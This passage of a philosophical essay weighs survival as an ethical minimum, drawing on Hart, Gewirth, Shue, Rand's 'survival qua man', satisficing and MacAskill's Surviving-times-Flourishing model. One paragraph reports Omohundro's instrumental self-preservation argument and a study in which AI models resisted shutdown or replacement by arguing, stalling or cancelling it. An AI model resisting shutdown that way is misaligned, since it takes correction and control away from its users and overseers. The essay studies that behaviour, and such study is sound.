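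It could even leave most people unprotected. Hart says a society must offer mutual restraint to some of its members, but not necessarily to all. He recalls the scene in *Huckleberry Finn* where Huck is asked whether a steamboat explosion hurt anyone and says no, although it killed a black man. Aunt Sally replies that this is lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. Masters in a slave society may respect one another's lives and regard the killing of a slave as damage to property. Hart mentions Nazi Germany and South Africa as parallels from his own time.

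The rough equality of individuals doesn't prevent one group from oppressing another. No master could control a plantation alone, but masters can cooperate and keep the people they rule from organising. How large a group they can oppress depends on their weapons and discipline. The claim that every workable code protects survival is therefore true only in the sense that every such code protects the survival of somebody, not necessarily everybody.

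In *Opening Hart's Concept of Law*, Sherwin (1986) argues that officials who cared only about themselves could run a system of coercion without violating Hart's minimum. Hoffmaster had suggested that the minimum contains a principle of fairness, since Hart worries about people who enjoy the benefits of the rules without accepting the burdens. Sherwin replies that a moral outlook requires a willingness to put what is right above one's own interests, and that the minimum does not guarantee this. He seems to be correct, since even a gang that sells protection has a selfish reason to keep its customers alive.

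Hart would probably not have objected much. He says that excluding people who are willing to accept the same restrictions would offend the principles that modern states profess. But those principles go beyond his minimum, so anyone who wants an ethical floor that protects every life has to defend them separately.

### From "I need" to "I have a right"

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought he could show that every agent has to accept such a principle, including the slave owner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument of his book *Reason and Morality* (1978). Anyone who acts has a purpose and regards it as good, at least in the sense of being worth achieving. Even a burglar does. To achieve any purpose, an agent needs freedom, which is control over what she does, and well-being, which at its most basic level includes life, health,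 food and shelter. So each agent has to reason as follows:

1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth thinks the last line follows because my only ground for claiming the rights is that I am an agent with purposes, and the same is true of everybody else who acts. He argues that an agent who denied having these rights would contradict what she already accepts by acting. He does not infer the rights from the bare fact that people need things. The rights also cover people who can be expected to act in the future, so a sleeping child has them, but a person in a permanent coma apparently does not.

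If the argument works, the stronger man may not push the weaker one off the plank, whether or not there is anyone to punish him. Hobbes and Hart could not establish this. Gewirth's principle also requires people to help those who can't secure these goods for themselves, as long as they can do so without giving up anything comparable. The crew of a passing boat would have to pick up the man in the water, but the man on the plank would not have to give up the plank.

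In *Alan Gewirth*, Brown groups the criticisms of this argument under three questions: whether an agent could refuse to think in moral terms at all, whether agents need to claim rights to their freedom and well-being, and whether they must grant others the rights they claim for themselves. Brown thinks the third question is still unsettled.

The claim that agents must assert rights is already hard to accept. Alasdair MacIntyre accepted that every agent needs some freedom and well-being, but he denied that needing something commits anyone to claiming a right to it. If I have a right to something, other people ought not to stop me from getting it, but nothing about what they ought to do follows from my merely needing it. Someone who claims a right because she has a certain characteristic must also grant it to everyone else who has that characteristic, but she can say she needs something without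 having to care that others need it too.

The trouble in Gewirth's argument starts with the word "should" in the third line. It might mean only that I want other people to leave me alone, or that my plans would go better if they did. Every agent can agree to that, but it gives nobody else a reason not to interfere. If "should" instead means that other people do have such a reason, the argument still has to show where it comes from, because the only reasons in it so far are mine.

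Gewirth thinks an agent who did not claim a right to freedom and well-being would be accepting that others may leave her without them, which she cannot accept. But she may refuse to accept that loss without thinking others would wrong her by causing it. A boxer who has to stay on his feet to win will do all he can to avoid being knocked down, but he doesn't think his opponent is wrong to try.

MacIntyre also argued that rights presuppose social rules that not every society has had, so claiming a right in a society without those rules would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money. Gewirth replied that people can act on a concept before they have a word for it. MacIntyre agreed, but still thought that the necessary institutions had to exist. This part of the objection seems weaker, because a man whose society had no such institutions could still think it wrong for someone to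 push him off the plank.

Gewirth replied to his critics that the agent's claim is at first prudential, not moral, because it rests on her own need to act. It becomes moral only when she extends it to everyone. But this makes the extension harder to justify. If I say others should keep away because that suits my purposes, consistency requires me to admit that you can say the same about me for the same reason. I can admit this and still take the plank. Extending a prudential claim to everyone shows only that each agent has a reason to protect itself, which was already true in Carneades' case.

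*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* offers a different defence. It argues that prudence requires people to identify with the role of a generic agent, meaning someone who acts, considered apart from any particular purposes. Someone who identifies with this role has a reason both to claim rights for herself and to recognise everyone else's. This would close the gap, since no generic agent is more important than another, but it is doubtful that prudence requires people to see themselves this way. A prudent woman has good reason to protect her ability to pursue whatever she may come to want, as well as her present aims, but it doesn't follow that she has to protect other people's ability to pursue theirs.

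Even if Gewirth is right, his principle is not quite a survival floor. It requires people to respect their own rights to freedom and well-being as well as other people's, but it doesn't clearly forbid the climber from risking her life. Choosing to climb is an exercise of her freedom, so anyone who thinks the principle forbids it would have to explain why her well-being should take priority over her freedom when the only life at risk is hers.

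### Rights that other rights depend on

Henry Shue, another American philosopher, avoids the step from needs to rights by starting with a right. His argument in *Basic Rights* (1980) is that:

1. Everyone has a right to something.
2. Some other things are necessary for enjoying any right, whatever it is a right to.
3. So everyone also has rights to those other things.

Two of Shue's basic rights are physical security, which is protection against murder, torture and assault, and subsistence, which includes clean air and water, enough food, clothing and shelter, and basic preventive health care. Suppose the law gives people a right to hold public meetings, but thugs beat up anyone who attends one. Shue would say that these people do not enjoy the right. The threat of hunger can have the same effect, because someone who depends on a landlord for her next meal can't easily attend a meeting he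 dislikes.

This argument applies the principle about necessary means to rights instead of ends. The version for individuals gave the author in the burning house a reason to live only as long as living served her ends. Shue's version has an advantage over it, because someone who gives up her security to exercise one right loses the protection on which all her rights depend. Shue therefore thinks that basic rights should come first when rights conflict.

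One objection is that people exercise rights without security or enough to eat. Hungry people vote, and a defendant can get a fair trial in a city where it is dangerous to walk home afterwards. Shue replies that people enjoy a right only when society guarantees it against the standard threats, not whenever they manage to exercise it. If an employer could stop a woman from voting by starving her but hasn't done so, she votes by luck or with his permission.

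The reply is a good one, but it makes the conclusion depend on how strong a guarantee has to be. No government can protect everybody from every murderer, and Shue asks only for reasonable protection against the usual dangers. Deciding how much protection is reasonable is like deciding how much risk a floor should allow, and the answer doesn't follow from the idea of a right. A critic could also say that people who can't read, or can't reach a courthouse, lack something they need for most of their rights. Shue can answer that only what is necessary for every right counts as basic, but he then has to show that subsistence meets this test and literacy does not.

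The argument also depends on its premise that everyone has some right. A slave owner who thinks that only masters have rights can accept the rest of the argument and conclude that only masters are entitled to security and food. Shue can show him that a right to property is worth little without protection from violence, but not that slaves have any rights. Among people who already accept the premise, though, the argument is powerful. It implies duties not to deprive people of security and subsistence, to protect them from those who would, and to help those who have already lost them. Like Hart's rules, these duties don't forbid the climber to risk his own life.

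### Whether every agent preserves itself

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that the instrumental reason to survive extends well beyond human beings. Almost any goal-directed system, he claimed, will tend to resist shutdown because a disabled system makes no further progress toward its goal (Chin, 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). Even a chess program whose only goal was to win would have a reason to stay on until the end of the game, though Rand's indestructible robot would face no shutdown to resist. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models in scenarios where a simulated user let the model decide something about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand its work to a replacement. In each scenario, the model might resist the outcome that served the user. The models protected themselves, for instance by arguing, stalling or cancelling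 the shutdown, in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

So agents can pursue goals without always protecting themselves. This doesn't refute Omohundro, because a system whose goal is to serve its user may have no reason to stay on when the user is better off without it. The resistance also doesn't show that any model values its own survival. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what a model does and make no claim about its intentions. When models did protect themselves, they cited what would happen to them in 37% of cases, their task in 30% and other people in 19%. One coding agent, asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory, resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. We would expect this increase if survival mattered as a means. But in another set of scenarios,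 models blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when threatened with permanent deletion and in 12% when threatened with restriction, so what happened to the model itself also made a difference. The researchers designed the scenarios to create pressure, so the rates do not measure how often models behave like this in ordinary use. Even a rate of 100% would not show whether an agent has any reason to survive once its survival no longer serves its goal.

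## Choosing among the actions the floor allows

An agent that is safe enough still has to decide what to do. Suppose a thirty-year-old cellist has two job offers, each for ten years. One is to work as a housekeeper on a millionaire's private island. He would provide excellent doctors and pay her generously at the end, but he would keep her passport, read her letters and not let her leave. The other is to play in a touring orchestra, with low pay, long bus journeys and the music she loves.

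| | Island | Orchestra |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being alive after ten years | 99% | 98% |
| Savings after ten years | £400,000 | £20,000 |
| Enjoyment, out of 100 | 35 | 80 |
| Free to leave | no | yes |

Both jobs meet a 95% floor, so the floor permits both without ranking them. It would permit the island even if she were miserable there every day. Critics can fairly object that a rule that treats servitude and a fulfilling career alike does not identify which outcomes are good.

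A defender can reply that a floor was never meant to guide the choice among the actions it allows. Hygiene regulations don't specify what a chef should cook either, and people don't generally consider that a flaw.

The floor changes what the cellist does only if she would otherwise have chosen something too dangerous. Suppose a smuggler offers her £1 million for ten years' work that she has an 80% chance of surviving. If she wants to enjoy her life and would hate smuggling, she will refuse even without the floor. If she wants the highest expected savings, counting them as nothing if she dies, the smuggler's offer is worth £800,000 and the island £396,000, so she would accept the offer if the floor didn't rule it out. Most people rarely get such offers. They worry about whom to marry or whether to change careers, and the floor usually allows all their options.

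### Survival "qua man"

A defender could answer the objection by making "survival" mean more than staying alive. They could say that a woman whose employer won't let her leave is merely existing, not surviving in the sense that matters. Rand seems to do something like this. Her standard of value is man's survival "qua man" ("as man"), and she denies that she means "a momentary or a merely physical survival".

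Long (2000), in *Reason and Value*, distinguishes two readings of "survival qua man." Under the bare reading, the goal is to stay alive, and "qua man" is only a reminder to use methods that work for human beings, such as thinking. Under the flourishing reading, "qua man" describes the goal itself, so someone could live to a hundred without achieving it. The cellist on the island survives qua man under the bare reading, but probably not under the flourishing one.

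Long finds support for both readings in Rand's writing. She despises the survival of a "mindless brute" who will obey any thug, but she adds that it may last only a week or a year, so she could be objecting either to how he lives or to how soon he will die. Her indestructible robot fits the bare reading better, because an immortal being could still succeed or fail at living well. A post at Cato Unbound (2010) cites her remark that life or death is "man's only fundamental alternative", which suggests that living means not dying. Her novels support the other reading. When John Galt's captors ask whether he wants to live, he replies that he wants it so passionately that he "will accept no substitute", although he could stay alive by giving in.

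The Objectivist philosopher David Kelley defended the bare reading in a 1992 review of *Liberty and Nature* for the magazine *Liberty*. In that book, Douglas Rasmussen and Douglas Den Uyl argue that the ultimate value is flourishing. Kelley asks how anyone could find out what flourishing includes. Rasmussen and Den Uyl answer that we learn from experience what human life needs, but Kelley thinks the only way to prove that something is a need is to show that people without it are less able to preserve themselves. He suspects that they made the virtues part of the goal to avoid having to prove that the virtues are means to it. He compares "flourishing" to "instinct" in animal psychology, a word that seems to explain behaviour but doesn't.

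Kelley's approach at least lets people study whether friendship or honest work helps them stay alive, much as doctors study diet. But he admits that Objectivists have not finished showing how every value serves survival, and the cellist's case suggests why this is difficult. Freedom would have to make her safer to count as a value, but the island is the safer job.

Eyal Mozes, another Objectivist, answers this in a commentary published with Long's essay. He thinks we should judge a way of living by what it can reasonably be expected to do for a person's survival, not by what happens to one individual. A lion that loses its mane may live as long if nothing hits it on the head, but it has still lost some protection. Mozes argues that people need reason, purpose and self-esteem in a similar way. Someone who avoided caring deeply about anything, so that no value could conflict with survival,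 would have little motive to think. Boredom might drive him to self-destructive habits, and he would probably die sooner. By this reasoning, ten years without a purpose of her own could put the cellist in danger later.

Mozes defends honesty on similar grounds. A habitual liar has to avoid careful thinkers, because they will notice his contradictions, but these are the people he could gain most from knowing. This is more convincing than saying that liars always get caught. Still, it is a claim about what usually happens, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dictators such as Stalin and Mao stayed alive through terror and bribery.

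Long's main objection is that Mozes must choose between survival and a person's values whenever they conflict. If survival takes priority, people should be good only while it is safe. Mozes partly accepts this consequence, since he thinks it would not be wrong to attack an innocent person in a lifeboat if one's own life depended on it. If the values take priority, survival is no longer the ultimate goal. Mozes says that Galt is not giving up a chance to live when he threatens suicide to protect Dagny, because he could not bear to live after letting his enemies torture her. Long replies that Galt should then be happy to let the torture happen if someone offered him a pill to forget it.

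Mozes also suggests that people's values become part of who they are, so asking whether someone could survive better without their values is like asking whether they could survive better without breathing. A floor based on this idea would be very demanding. Long points out that if surviving meant keeping all one's characteristics, nobody could lose weight or learn Arabic, and wicked people would have to stay wicked. If only the good characteristics must be kept, something other than survival must determine which ones are good.

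The case for flourishing starts from the fact that some things are parts of a goal rather than means to it. Playing the slow movement is part of playing a symphony, so nobody has to show that it helps the orchestra reach the end. In *More Different Than You Think*, Den Uyl and Rasmussen (2024) regard friendship, knowledge, health and courage as parts of a flourishing life in the same way. Friendship is their best example. Someone who helps a friend only after working out that they will gain from it is treating the friend as a means, and that kind of friendship is not part of a good life.

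This seems truer to how people live than Kelley's account. It also avoids the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's objection that, on the bare reading, a long, unhappy life would be as good as a long, happy one. But Kelley's question is still a good one, because people who agree that flourishing is the goal can disagree about what it includes. According to New Ideal's *“Man’s Life” as the Standard of Value*, Aristotle thought a life of moneymaking fell short of the ideal because people take it up only when they lack resources. Rand, in contrast, wrote that the words "to make money" hold the essence of human morality.

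Long thinks people can settle such disagreements as they settle other philosophical ones, by starting from what seems plausible, looking for contradictions among their beliefs and revising them. He admits that this may not lead everyone to the same answer, but lists of the goods in a human life can be reasonable without being provable. Bidinotto (1994) criticizes both camps more sharply. When someone asks why people should reason, he says, the answer "because man is a rational animal" only repeats that they do. He also complains that the need to survive settles few choices. Nobody needs lobster instead of beef to stay alive, and a single woman may need a job, but she doesn't need one running a railroad.

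In Cato Unbound's *Survival, Flourishing, and Intuition*, Huemer suggests that Rand probably had no settled view on whether the ethical goal is survival or flourishing. He finds flourishing much more plausible, and doubts that *Atlas Shrugged* would have impressed him if its heroes were centenarians studying actuarial tables. But he thinks survival better fits the foundations Rand was trying to lay, because it looks like a fact about living things, whereas people apparently have to rely on intuition to know what flourishing is.

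The same difficulty affects the survival floor. The dependence premise supports protecting only the cellist's ability to value things, which she keeps on the island. A requirement that she also flourish needs its own argument. Flourishing would also be an odd minimum for every acceptable action to meet, since many decent lives fall short of it. It makes more sense to keep the floor low and use flourishing to choose among the actions that meet it.

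### Completing the rule

The most obvious way to choose is to maximise some good. The cellist would join the orchestra to maximise enjoyment but go to the island to maximise savings. The rule cannot help her until she knows which good to maximise, and this raises Kelley's question about flourishing again.

She still has to count the risk of death when choosing among options that meet the floor. Suppose a rival orchestra would be slightly more enjoyable, at 81 points instead of 80, but flies in old planes that reduce her chance of survival from 98% to 95.1%. If she compares only enjoyment, she will accept an extra 2.9 percentage points of risk for one more point of enjoyment. If she multiplies enjoyment by the chance of survival, the original orchestra is better, by 78.4 to 77.0.

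Maximising also rules out any choice that is adequate but not the best. The cellist would break the rule by joining an orchestra that scored 79 for enjoyment when another option scored 80. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the term "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough. If the cellist's standard for enjoyment is 50, she may join the orchestra but not go to the island, while a standard of 30 allows either.

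The standard objection to satisficing is that it permits people to choose something worse for no reason. Suppose the orchestra offers her two contracts, identical except that one gives her more solos and would raise her enjoyment from 80 to 90. Since 80 is good enough, she may sign the worse contract. A satisficer can reply that looking for something better takes time and effort, which is why sensible people stop looking for a flat once they find one they like. But she already has both offers, so she doesn't need to search. A better reply is that signing the worse contract would be foolish but not morally wrong. That may be enough to defend satisficing as a moral rule, but satisficing is still poor advice for someone who wants to know what to do.

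The same objection applies to the survival floor. If the orchestra offers the cellist a seat on a safer bus at no cost, a 95% floor lets her refuse it.

A defender who is mainly worried about servitude could add further minimums. If every acceptable job must leave the worker free to resign, the cellist cannot go to the island, however well it pays. A decent argument for this minimum is that a person who can't leave can pursue very little of what she values. The argument is weaker than the one about death, since a captive can still value things and pursue some of them. But the minimum fits Gewirth's view that agents need freedom as well as well-being, and it would exclude some of the dreadful arrangements that Hart's minimum allows.

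No similar argument supports a minimum level of enjoyment, since unhappy people still pursue all sorts of things. Adding minimums also makes it more likely that no option will meet them all. If the cellist also had to save £100,000, neither job would qualify. Even a good set of minimums would not help her choose between the orchestra and a teaching post if both met them.

The cellist could decide for herself. Rasmussen argues in Cato Unbound's *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* that flourishing differs from person to person and that ethical principles don't specify the details, so people need practical wisdom. He imagines a university choosing between him and Long for an endowed chair. Each man might be better off getting it, and no principle guarantees that their interests will agree. The orchestra may be right for the cellist and wrong for a colleague who hates travelling. If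 she has a sister who can't work, she might even have good reason to take the island job and send her sister the money.

On Den Uyl and Rasmussen's view, people should make their own choices because the right answer depends on their circumstances, but they can still get it wrong. They say that even if a man detests exercise and will never do any, it can still be true that he ought to exercise. "It's up to you" is a disappointing answer to someone who has asked for advice, but on this view it doesn't mean that whatever she chooses is right.

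This is probably the best way to complete the rule for an individual, as long as it includes the minimum on freedom. If the cellist joins the orchestra and regrets it, she can resign and try something else, but if she goes to the island, she can't make another choice for ten years.

### Surviving and flourishing for humanity

People who want the long-term future to go well have a similar problem. They can try to prevent catastrophes such as human extinction, or they can try to improve the future that humanity will have if it avoids them. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for paying more attention to improving the future in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series published by a research organisation. He and Phil Trammell set out a simple model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, which goes roughly like this:

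1. Give the total extinction of life from Earth a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 100%.
2. The expected value of the future is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the value of the future if we do, plus the chance of not surviving multiplied by its value if we don't.
3. If we don't survive, the future is worth about 0, so only the first part of the sum remains.
4. Assume that nothing we do now changes the chance of surviving later centuries. That chance then scales all our options equally and can't affect which is best.
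5. So value ≈ Surviving × Flourishing, where Surviving is the chance of getting through this century and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we continue to survive.

MacAskill's main example puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%.

| | Surviving | Flourishing | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Remove all the risk | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
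| Improve the future slightly | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 2 points |
| Reach the best feasible future | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |

Making survival certain would add 2 points, while achieving full flourishing would add 72, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

The numbers are illustrative. MacAskill's own estimate of the risk is a little below 20%, and his low figure for Flourishing depends on a separate argument that even a future most people would call a utopia could miss nearly all of the possible value. MacAskill and Trammell consider a range of estimates reasonable. The ratio falls from 36 to 1.9 if Surviving is 65% and Flourishing is 50%, and rises to 9,801 if Surviving is 99% and Flourishing is 1%.

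"Surviving" also has a special meaning in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which defines "not-Surviving" as anything that locks humanity into a future worth almost nothing. If an artificial superintelligence with no worthwhile goals permanently took control but left people alive, that would count. MacAskill and Trammell define "almost nothing" as within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If the best feasible future is vast enough, billions of people could live contentedly on Earth for centuries and still fall within that margin, as long as nothing better ever followed. But a pandemic that killed every human might not count as not-Surviving, because MacAskill and Trammell think another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. Like Rand's "survival qua man", their term depends a good deal on quality, not just on whether people stay alive.

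The model gives survival a special role, because nothing else can make up for a Surviving of zero, but it gives Flourishing the same role, which fits Lee's view that life itself is neutral. The model contains no floor. Suppose a policy reduced Surviving from 80% to 50% and doubled Flourishing to 20%. The value of the future, which is the product of the two, would rise from 8% to 10%, so someone who only maximised value would adopt the policy. A floor of 75% on Surviving would forbid it. MacAskill and Trammell don't propose any such gamble.

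The main objection to their conclusion concerns tractability, or how much progress a given amount of work would make. The 72 points help to decide what to work on only if somebody knows how to gain some of them. On MacAskill's figures, closing one thirty-sixth of 1% of the gap in Flourishing would do as much good as removing 1% of the risk. Work on Flourishing could therefore be 36 times less tractable and still do as much good. MacAskill and Trammell guess that it is 10 to 100 times less tractable, a range that includes 36. They also say that work on Flourishing may not produce results in time if AI systems as capable as people arrive within a few years.

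They offset this with a guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected. Most people want to stay alive, and they estimate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. Hardly anyone would pay to correct a subtle moral mistake that people might make in a thousand years. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that the two kinds of work deserve roughly comparable priority, a much more cautious conclusion than the ratio of 36 suggests.

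MacAskill and Trammell also argue that preventing a catastrophe is worth less if badly run worlds are the more dangerous ones. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Flourishing still averages 10% and risk 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so the future they saved is worth only 1.9% on average. Removing all the risk would then add 0.38 points, instead of the 2 it would add if risk and Flourishing were unrelated. MacAskill and Trammell mention a possible exception to the link between danger and worse futures. If computers can get far more out of each calculation than they do now, AI could be more dangerous and the best future could also be better.

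In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a reader thought the argument assumed a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill replied that because he puts Flourishing at 10% or less, not flourishing is the larger problem as long as the risk is below 90%. This follows from the model, because closing the whole gap in Flourishing gains more than removing all the risk whenever Surviving is higher than Flourishing. But he agreed that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. At an 80% risk, with Flourishing at 10%, closing the gap gains only 2.25 times as much as removing the risk.

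A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the people in charge of AI are already aiming at flourishing. They may well be aiming at prosperity, but MacAskill means something more ambitious by flourishing. He points out that medieval peasants would probably think today's rich countries had achieved their dream of a land of plenty, but these countries are far from perfect.

*The Last Step*, an essay responding to the series, praises the model for treating the survival of civilisation as a variable in its own right instead of only adding up individual lives, but argues that MacAskill "stops one step short" of a firmer foundation. Someone who thinks survival is more fundamental than flourishing could object that a variable in a product can still be traded off, as the 50% policy shows. But the model already counts extinction as a total loss, so, as with the climber, they would need a further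 reason to forbid the trade.

MacAskill would aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state of society that could guide itself towards near-best outcomes, rather than try to describe the best feasible future. He thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what that future would be like, and that movements devoted to a narrow ideal have done terrible harm. He suggests that a viatopia would have a very low risk of catastrophe, allow many moral views to flourish and keep many possible futures open. This is close to what the cellist needs, which is enough safety to go on and enough freedom to change course. But anyone who wanted to turn "very low" into a floor for humanity would still have to decide how much risk of extinction to accept.
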